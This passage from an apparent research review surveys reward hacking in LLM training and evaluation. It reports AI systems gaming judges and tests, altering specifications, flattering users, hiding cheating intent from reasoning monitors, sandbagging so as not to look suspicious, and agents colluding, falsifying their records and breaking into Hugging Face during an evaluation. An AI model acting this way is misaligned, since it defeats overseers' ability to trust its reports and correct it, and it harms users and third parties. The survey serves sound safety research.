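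*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score with judges that don't. Both kinds were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained to imitate the scores of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which served as the gold standard. On a fixed set of responses, the two kinds agreed with the gold standard about equally well.

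Policies trained on judges without reasoning followed the familiar curve, in which the proxy reward rises while the gold score falls. Policies trained on reasoning judges scored high on both.

When the researchers read the responses, they found that the model with the most successful strategy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, refused the request for breaking a usage policy, made up a policy to fit the request, and added an assessment praising the refusal. The gold-standard judge gave these responses high scores, although its instructions included a rule against responses designed to win high scores. The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 judges the responses. The model won about 90% of its creative writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several much stronger models.

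A relatively weak policy had thus learned to exploit two strong judges, one of which was not used in its training. The gold score could not reveal the problem because the reasoning judges had learned from the gold standard and shared its weakness. Gao and colleagues' gold scores may have missed some exploitation for the same reason, since their gold standard and proxies were all reward models built on GPT-3.

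Reasoning judges also take a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues ran the judge on as many processors as they used to train the policy, which roughly doubled the hardware. The judges worked well only if they had learned from the gold standard's written reasoning as well as its scores.

### Human raters

Gao and colleagues point out that their design cannot detect errors in the human labels themselves. People may choose an output that only appears to do what they want. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

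In 2024, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen and colleagues, tested whether language models learn to exploit human raters. People approved the models' wrong answers more often after the models were trained on human feedback. The change in the policy had raised the raters' false positive rate, as it can with an automatic checker, so human judgement is also exploitable.

Both policies and the tools that help raters have improved since that study. Repeating it would be expensive because it would need verdicts from ordinary raters and a more reliable answer to each question. Most experiments on human feedback avoid this expense by using a model in place of the raters, as Gao and colleagues did, so they cannot show how often people would be fooled.

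### Verified code

A policy trained against a formal checker can also change the statement it has to prove. Suppose the task is to write a function that removes duplicates from a list and to prove it correct. If the policy deletes the requirement that the output contain no repeats, it can return the list unchanged and prove everything that remains. The checker accepts this program, and it also accepts one where the policy has added a line that makes the checker assume the result.

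Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, designed a reward to prevent this. Each task comes with a fixed specification, and the policy writes the program and the proof over up to 20 turns, with feedback from the checker. An audit then compares the specification in the submitted program with the original and searches for unproved assumptions. The score is

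s = Ω − 1 (if the specification changed) − 3 (if the proof assumes what it should show) + 2 (if the program passes the checker and the audit)

Ω is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the proof is complete. The checker breaks the proof into obligations, such as showing that the result is correct or that the program never reads past the end of a list. Ω is a weighted average of the share of obligations proved in each category. For example, if a policy proves two of the three obligations about the result (weight 1) and all the safety obligations (weight 0.5), Ω is (2/3 + 0.5) / 1.5, or about 0.78.

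A complete and honest solution therefore scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial one between 0 and 1. Changing the specification brings the score to 0 or below, and assuming the result brings it to −2 or below. A policy that submits nothing gets −1.5, so an honest attempt scores higher than giving up or cheating on the proof. The number of obligations is fixed before the policy starts, so it cannot raise Ω by setting itself trivial ones.

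The policy's solve rate on held-out problems from DafnyBench, a collection of small verified programs, rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. With a reward that gave credit only for complete solutions, and the same settings otherwise, it reached 71.0%. Such a reward gives the policy no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails, while Ω still gives a nearly finished proof a different score from a hopeless one. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 62 problems, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

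On SWE-Proof, which is based on real problems in Python projects, the share rose from 56.3% to 100%. The proofs are about a simplified model of the project's code. When the policy also had to fix the project itself, its patches passed the project's own tests in 72.5% of cases, up from 59.6%. So despite the perfect record on the formal check, 27.5% of the patches either did not work or were wrongly rejected by the tests.

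These are the best results for any reward source in these experiments, and the audit needs little computation. But people or other models had already written the specifications. The median specification is 117 lines long in SWE-Proof, compared with 16 in DafnyBench, so writing one for every new request would take a lot of work.

### Gains from random rewards

Some policies improve even when the reward is unrelated to their answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A random reward has a J of 0, so in theory accuracy should not change systematically. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

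One explanation is that the training algorithm itself favours some responses. Clipping can make common responses even more common. Qwen often solves math problems by writing code-like steps, which works well, so using them more often would raise accuracy without any information from the reward.

A second explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced clear gains on these problems, while random and incorrect rewards produced small, unstable gains or none.

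*Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that memory is not the full explanation. It found that random rewards improved Qwen and Llama on some tasks that suited them, but not Llama on mathematics or either model on hard logic puzzles. On this view, random rewards can be enough to bring out an ability the model already has. These explanations can all be partly true, and the studies used different prompts and settings, so the question is still open.

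The dispute matters for the other results because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model, and most used mathematics. If such a model improves under a random reward, its improvement under a noisy checker is weak evidence about the checker. Lv and colleagues' result on MATH-500 is open to this doubt, especially since Llama collapsed at a lower noise level. The experiments with planted triggers and leaky tests are less open to it, because the researchers repeated them with other model families and did not rely on old math problems.

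The survey is also limited by the size of its policies, which rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading models of 2026. Small policies may never come across a trick. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, one Qwen model never wrote the word "python", so rewarding the word had no effect on it. A more capable policy can behave in more ways, including interfering with its grader in ways that a small model never would.

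## Records from production training and deployed models

Developers train their leading models with far more compute than most controlled experiments use, and without deliberately making the rewards faulty. Some have published accounts of what went wrong. These accounts show which failures occur in practice but not how often, because developers choose what to publish. Developers also rarely test a suspected cause by repeating the training without it.

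### User ratings and flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

These ratings cost almost nothing to collect, and they are informative. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users also tend to favour agreeable answers, so a policy can earn more reward by agreeing with them. OpenAI thinks the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

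OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. The model did well on the standard evaluations, none of which measured flattery. It also did well in a small user trial, but that trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the reward, so it had the same weakness. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial liked it.

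After two days of monitoring real use, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt and then restored the previous version of the model. The company said it would add tests for flattery and would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

It is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The same update changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not compare the model with one trained without the ratings.

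### Loopholes in coding tests

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a training run in which a coding agent had to make software pass its tests. The agent found that it could end the program before all the tests had run, or raise an error that made the testing software skip them. These tricks worked on many tasks, unlike the accidental mistakes that Zhang found in small policies trained on MBPP. The researchers could detect this cheating by having a second language model read the agent's written reasoning, where the agent often stated its plan.

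Later that year, researchers at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it games tests. They fine-tuned a model on documents about reward hacking, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. Once the model was hacking in more than 2% of attempts, it did worse on all six of their tests for broader misalignment. This did not happen when they discouraged hacking in a comparison run on the same environments.

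The comparison makes this stronger evidence about cause than most production records, but weaker evidence about how often hacking starts, since the model had already learned about the tricks from the documents. It also suggests that an exploitable test can cause harm beyond the task it scores.

One remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable, so that taking it is no longer disobedient. This leaves the loophole open but is meant to limit what the model learns from using it. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), this helps only partly, and the model may still generalise in undesirable ways.

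### Penalties on written reasoning

A developer could penalise a model for stating a plan to cheat. When Baker and colleagues tried this, the agent learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. They recommended against putting strong pressure on a model's reasoning, because developers would lose a way to notice hacks.

Google later found a similar effect in a training run where a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the account from Google's October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

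The fall in open discussion of hacks greatly overstates the improvement. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would fall only from 89 to 80.

The penalty was exploitable because the model could avoid it by writing less about its shortcuts. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. Google later analysed the affected run by comparing the solutions with the reasoning. A developer who watched only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking was becoming rarer.

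### A judge overwhelmed by code

A research team at Meta saw a policy defeat a language-model judge while training agents on simulated smartphone tasks. Their checker, described in *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), compares each action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a reference solution. Fixed rules compare details that must match exactly, such as which email the agent answered, and a language model compares free text, such as the content of a message.

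In search tasks, the agent only looks things up and sends the user an answer, so the verdict depends mostly on the language model judge. The agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept wrong answers. The researchers added a general check on text style, and in later runs they found that it stopped this exploit and prevented further hacking.

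The fix took little work because the trick was easy to recognise once someone had read the outputs. Froger and colleagues do not say how long the later runs lasted or how often the agent had succeeded before the fix. These were research runs, so they are only indirect evidence about how Meta trains its products.

The team also compared its checker with a language model working alone, using 450 attempts that people had labelled. The combined checker agreed with the labels 98% of the time, with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95. The language model alone agreed 72% of the time, with a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.83. Based on these figures, the language model alone accepted about a third of the failed attempts, while the combined checker accepted fewer than 1%. Adding fixed rules therefore made the reward much more faithful, but the policy could still exploit the part of the verdict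 that the rules did not cover.

### Learning what the grader wants

Removing a loophole may make a policy harmless if it has learned only that one trick, but a policy that has learned to work out what its grader rewards could look for another. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested for the second kind of policy in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during training. They measured whether a model's behaviour changed when its beliefs about the grader changed.

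Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

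A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

The researchers needed opposing preferences because a model could assume that users want whatever the grader rewards, and follow the grader only to please them. They also tested neutral matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training continued, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents described conflicts between other authorities, such as users and EU law, the model's preferences changed little.

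The saved versions had received no safety training, so these rates don't apply to the o3 model that OpenAI released. The researchers also could not rule out that something else in the documents favoured one side. Still, the results show a problem that better agreement figures would not reveal. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that follows the grader earns the same reward as one that follows the developer, so training can't distinguish between them until the grader makes a mistake.

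Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's own reports. In about 5% of sampled training attempts, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning had mentioned. A Claude Mythos model that had gained access to the correct labels submitted an imperfect solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

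### An attack aimed at the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and reasoning.

An agent passed a task in this evaluation by submitting a secret string, which was supposed to prove that it had broken into a test system. Many agents were given impossible tasks by mistake. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and within hours they worked out how to produce the secret strings without solving the tasks.

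The agents kept going because they believed that the scorer would also check their records for how they had obtained the strings. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented that check. The agents nonetheless looked for ways to fool it, including by altering their own records. About 7% of the records that METR evaluated contained small falsifications. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked rather than at stealing answers.

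The string was exploitable because an agent could produce it without doing the task. The agents believed there was a second check but did not give up, perhaps because honest work on an impossible task could never succeed. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI confirmed its involvement.

This was an evaluation, so the agents' scores were not used to train them at the time. METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents from training or OpenAI's planned remedies, and it can't show which rewards in training led the agents to behave this way. The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR has since called for investigations that try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs.

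METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR also acknowledges worrying about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators, though it stands by its conclusions.

An incident like this has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the agents' contact with one another made them cheat more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with no shared record, the rate was 70% for agents that had earlier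 seen an accepted cheat and 32% for those that had seen an empty record. Developers who train agents in teams may therefore need to hide detected cheats from other agents as well as refuse to reward them.

### Lower rates in newer models

The newest models from some developers cheat much less in tests. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table gives some of the results for the 20 models, partly as Faisal reports them.

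| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. The estimates are imprecise. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, though even its upper end is below the estimate for the older Opus 5. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and sells private evaluations to AI developers.

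OpenAI says that in its own tests, too, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as getting around controls. Højmark and colleagues note that METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

Gray Swan defines cheating more broadly than reward hacking in training. The definition includes tampering with a scorer and crossing a boundary to reach a goal. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using. The test measures how a finished model behaves, so a low rate of cheating does not show that the developer has found an unexploitable reward source. The developer may have repaired its graders, or trained the model separately not to cheat.

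A low rate can also mean that the model recognises the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tests this in a small experiment and calls the results very tentative. In one environment with a planted shortcut, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

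On the author's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two have the same rate in Gray Swan's tests. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task with no planted shortcut. The author tentatively thinks that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 and has improved mainly at avoiding recognisable traps.

According to Transformer, a news site about AI, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra much harder to monitor than earlier models and remarkably aware of being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its rate of bad behavior will be lower in tests than in training or ordinary use. None of the published rates can show how large that difference is.

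### Hacks that nobody counted

User reports cover ordinary use, but they include only the failures that users notice and choose to write about. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model labelled 217 of them, or 6%, as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the tasks that went well, so the 6% doesn't measure how often agents hack. It may also understate reward hacking's share of all misbehaviour, because users notice a deleted file more easily than a program that only appears to work.

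Asking a model whether it cheated is not a dependable way to find out. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked.

Checking attempts for cheating can substantially lower the measured pass rate. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. When models were given no instruction against cheating, 37.1% of passes involved it. Some models found published solutions online, and others read the answers from the evaluation's files. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of attempts passed without cheating.

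An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark, and another had found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. The audits covered different models, and NIST counted all logs instead of only passes, so cheating that the earlier audits missed may explain only part of the difference. But if a developer had trusted the earlier figures and rewarded such passes in training, more than a third of the passes could have reinforced cheating without anyone noticing.

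In the same study, strict instructions against cheating reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although they made four models cheat more. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the evaluation's software.

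## Experiments that combine reward sources

Every reward source has proved too expensive, too narrow or too easy to exploit on at least some tasks. But a developer can combine several, using one to detect errors in another.

If an output must satisfy two checkers, fewer wrong outputs pass but more right ones fail. Accepting outputs that satisfy either checker has the opposite effect. Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two MATH-500 checkers, which give the rules a J of 0.90 and the language model a J of 0.50. If their errors are independent, requiring both to accept gives a J of 0.75 and letting either accept gives 0.65, so both combinations are worse than the rules alone. A second source helps only if it does well on the outputs where the first does badly.

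### Tests plus a monitor

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team combined tests, which check only the finished program, with a monitor that checks how the agent produced it. The team had already removed later changes from the code repositories, because these could contain the fix, and had cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. After that, some tricks no longer helped. Attempts that tampered with the evaluation software passed 41% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. But attempts that retrieved a published solution passed 72% of the time. Such retrieval occurred in only 4.3% of attempts, but training could make it more common.

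The monitor compares each attempt's commands, network connections and file edits with a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original fix, and penalises any match. After each stretch of training, the team sampled new attempts, favouring those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor. An AI agent read the sample to find new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the list before training continued. The tests and the monitor score every attempt, while the more expensive agent reads only some.

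The table compares the trained models on three benchmarks. A pass is clean if the monitor found no shortcut. The last two columns add clean passes and passes with a shortcut.

| Benchmark | Clean passes, no monitor | Clean passes, monitor | Shortcut passes, no monitor | Shortcut passes, monitor | All passes, no monitor | All passes, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% | 64.98% | 41.35% | 0.70% | 77.84% | 65.68% |
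| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% | 66.33% | 23.76% | 0.84% | 74.49% | 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% | 50.27% | 20.61% | 0.13% | 54.04% | 50.40% |
| Average | 40.22% | 60.53% | 28.57% | 0.56% | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The overall pass rate fell by nearly eight points, so a developer who looked only at the test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

The same monitor determines which passes count as clean in training and in these results. A pass that uses a shortcut missing from the monitor's list counts as clean, and the penalty creates an incentive to find such shortcuts. The definition can also understate the unmonitored model's ability, since an agent that looked up a fix might have solved the problem without it. The 20-point gain in clean passes may therefore reflect both better programming and fewer shortcuts on problems the model could already solve. Independent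 audits of clean passes could show how many shortcuts remain, and rerunning the unmonitored model without internet access would show how much it relied on looking up fixes.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) used a simpler monitor made of fixed rules. Its agent worked on command-line tasks and lost reward for destructive commands, such as deleting a whole directory. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. The success rate was 9.7% with the penalties and 12.2% without, a difference well within the variation between runs. The agent issued about 13 useful commands per attempt instead of 4, so it did not become passive.

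Such penalties can also provide a learning signal when every attempt in a group fails. If three of eight failed attempts delete important files, the penalty distinguishes them from the other five. But the penalties must accompany a reward for success. When Li and Shi used penalties alone, the policy learned to do nothing. Persuasive text from a policy can't change how a fixed rule scores it, but the rules only cover behavior that someone anticipated.

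### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, showed how a penalty can teach a policy to avoid detection by its monitor. They used the Countdown puzzle, in which a model must combine a list of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model submits a solution and a function that tests it, and gets full reward if the solution passes that test. It can cheat by writing a test that always passes, deleting the check that each number appears only once, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor recognised only tests that always pass.

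When the researchers penalised attempts that the monitor flagged, the policy, Qwen3-8B, stopped using the first trick but deleted the check in about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. From the monitor's records, it would have seemed that the policy no longer cheated.

The researchers' own method, GRAFT, leaves the reward unchanged. It adds two sets of neurons to the model and trains only those. Attempts that the monitor does not flag update both sets, while flagged attempts update only the second, which the researchers delete after training. An attempt that evades the monitor receives no more reward than a flagged one, so the policy has no incentive to evade it.

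Before the deletion, the policy cheated in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, it almost never cheated in any way, and its solve rate on a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. Sending the flagged attempts to the second set was essential, because when both sets learned from every attempt, the policy still cheated about 22% of the time after the deletion.

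In this experiment, the undetected tricks never spread because the detected one already earned full reward. The result might have been worse if the policy had found an undetected trick first. GRAFT can also delete useful skills along with the hacks, because the second set learns from honest attempts too. To limit this, the researchers train the first set on its own as well, ideally on tasks without loopholes. Without this step, performance fell to near zero on two of six toy tasks.

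The evidence so far comes from small experiments. The largest model that Ward and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning had 8 billion parameters, the tasks required only one response, and the monitors were simple rules with known blind spots. A 32-billion-parameter model was trained only to imitate recorded attempts, with one training run per method.

A related approach detects hacking from the model's internal activity. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that did this with Phi-4-mini, which had tampered with its grader in 99.9% of attempts. The researchers reduced the advantage of attempts whose internal activity resembled taking a shortcut. The hack rate fell to 24.9%, and the share of problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

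### Judges that run the product

To score web pages, the Qwen Team combined a language model's judgement with evidence from a browser. When the judge was given only screenshots and source code, policies learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores without improving the page.

In the browser-based version, one model plans a list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A program carries them out and records what happens, and a judge scores the recording and the code against a checklist. The policy trained on these scores did better on test tasks, and its pages did not keep getting longer. Training a model on the best of four attempts, as chosen by the judge, also raised its score from 78 to 84 on the team's human evaluation.

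Every page is actually tested, but only with actions the planner chooses in advance, because an agent that explored the page step by step would take more compute. The planner therefore cannot investigate anything unexpected. The judge is also still a language model that reads the code, so the policy may find other ways to get undeserved high scores from it.

The team's judge for whole software projects has a harder task, because a short description leaves most details open. The judge turns the description into a checklist, writes its own tests and gives an overall score. The team compared these scores with the results of existing test suites for 104 projects. Early versions often read the code without running it. Some repaired the program's bugs before grading it, or explained away failed tests. With better instructions, the judge picked the best of up to four candidates for 67.4% of projects,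 up from 57.9%. Even more detailed instructions lowered the share to 59.6%, apparently because the judge could not follow them all.

The team then used the judge to filter training examples. A model trained on about 9,100 selected examples scored 23.5 on new projects, compared with 21.6 for a random selection of the same size and 11.4 before training, so the judge was informative. Training on all 19,050 examples raised the score further, to 24.8, but took more computation. This experiment can't show whether a policy would learn to exploit the judge, because the examples existed before the judge scored them.

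### Users as the trusted part

The Qwen Team also trained models on its labelled conversations between software engineers and a coding assistant, which comprise 535,737 exchanges in 125,528 sessions. The engineers provided the trusted information, and using a language model to label their replies made that information cheap to use.

Discarding the work that users disliked lowered the average score on three coding benchmarks to 37.2%, from 41.8% when the model imitated everything. Giving disliked work slightly less weight instead raised the score to 44.4%, presumably because even a rejected attempt contains many sensible steps. The best method made responses with positive feedback more likely and those with negative feedback less likely, while still imitating the neutral ones. It raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% to 59.8% and on an internal benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%.

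The policy learned from a fixed record, so it could not try out new ways to please users during training. This made the feedback safer to use than the live ratings behind GPT-4o's flattery, but the record contained no feedback on the new policy's behaviour. If the team repeats the process with sessions from each new model, the incentive to please users may return, though more slowly.

### A model for the answers that rules reject

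Fixed rules for checking mathematics answers rarely accept a wrong one, so a hybrid checker can accept whatever the rules accept and send only the rejected answers to a language model. Gupta and Joshi describe one that used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points, and added 6% to the time per training step. Another hybrid checker improved results by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%.

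The language model can recover right answers that the rules reject, but every wrong answer it accepts is a new false positive. With the rules for MATH-500, a model that recovers 84% of wrongly rejected answers improves J only if it accepts fewer than about 9% of wrong ones. The study of the first hybrid did not report how often its model accepts wrong answers. In the study of the second, a policy learned to exploit a model fine-tuned to check answers, and the policy's reward diverged from its true accuracy after about 450 steps.

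A developer can also use the model to measure the rules' errors instead of using it to overrule the rules. One method sends about 10% of rejected answers to a small model, estimates the rules' false negative rate and adjusts the training update to compensate. When researchers planted errors that depended on the answer's format, the method raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With natural errors, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. The method would not stop a policy from exploiting false positives, because it corrects only for right answers that the rules reject.

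### Majority votes with a few trusted labels

When a problem has no answer key, a policy can answer it many times and treat its most common answer as correct. This takes very few resources and works surprisingly well at first. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so even when the majority answer is wrong, most of them don't match it and correctly get no reward.

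This advantage disappears as the policy becomes more consistent. If all its attempts at a problem give the same wrong answer, they all receive full reward. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Average accuracy can also fail to reveal the harm. Across three models in another study, training on majority votes made 21.6% of problems unsolvable for the policy and only 0.7% newly solvable, yet average accuracy stayed level or rose.

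One remedy is to reward the majority answer only after a system has translated it into a formal statement and proved it in Lean. This requires proving only one answer per problem, however many attempts the policy makes. In the experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, this method did about as well as training on the true answers. One model averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks with this method and 35.56 with the true answers. But the translation step could still be exploited, because a policy could settle on wrong answers whose faulty translations were easy to prove.

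Another remedy is to obtain true labels for some of the problems. Labeling 20% of them prevented a collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose at random. The choice matters because a true label adds little if the majority answer was already right.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applied the same principle to human preferences. GPT-4o first labeled the better response in every pair. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, then looked for pairs where its scores disagreed with the labels or barely differed between the two responses. These pairs included many of GPT-4o's mistakes, so the researchers had people label some of the pairs and trained a new reward model. They gave the human labels extra weight, left out many of the doubtful AI labels, and then repeated the process.

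Human labels for 6% of the pairs in a collection of chatbot responses raised agreement with human preferences on new pairs from 74.7% to 89.6%. For a collection of summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs helped much less. At $1 per comparison, human labels for 6% of 50,000 pairs would cost $3,000, plus less than $500 for the AI labels, compared with $50,000 for human labels on every pair.

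Policies trained on the resulting labels did better than policies trained entirely on human labels. Their responses to the chatbot prompts beat the starting model's 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for the fully human labels, though a language model judged these comparisons. Xu and colleagues think their procedure removed some of the noise in the human raters' labels. The experiment shows that a few well-chosen human labels can make a source more faithful, but because the policies learned from a fixed set of responses, it did not test whether a policy could exploit the reward model.

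Labels chosen this way can't replace random audits. They overrepresent cases that already look doubtful, so they don't give the overall error rate. They can also miss exploits that both the AI labeller and the reward model confidently approve.

### Retrained judges and panels

Gupta and Joshi report that, across ten training runs, retraining a judge on known tricks cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42. The retraining prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused on two sets of problems. The median number of false positives fell less, from 168 to 40, because a few collapsed runs accounted for much of the original average.

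The retrained judges were still vulnerable to new tricks, and the experiment covered only one combination of policy and judge. Of the 58 studies in the survey, only seven tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each with one task or a few models.

Another option is to use several judges, so that a trick has to fool most of them. If each judge is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of nine is right 98% of the time. But the study of nine leading judges found that they were equivalent to only about two independent ones. Two independent judges, with ties settled by a coin toss, are right 80% of the time, no better than one.

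Statisticians often estimate the number of independent votes as

n / (1 + (n − 1) · c)

where n is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges are worth two independent ones if c is about 0.44. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth only about 2.3. Judges probably share errors because they learned from similar data and find the same responses persuasive. Adding a test or a proof checker may therefore help more than adding another language model.

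A developer can also give less weight to judges that tend to make the same mistakes. In one study, this beat majority voting on most benchmarks and protected a panel against two of the known tricks. In the study of nine judges, better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Neither study trained a policy on the combined verdicts.

### Critics and debate

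A second model can also help the reviewer find mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. Reviewers working with this critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The critic makes each human verdict more accurate, but the developer still has to pay for the reviewer's time.

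In debate, the critic has an opponent. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarises mixed results from earlier experiments. In 2022, debates between people did not significantly improve the accuracy of human judges. Later debates between skilled people did improve accuracy, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first study to show that training models to debate could make a judge more accurate.

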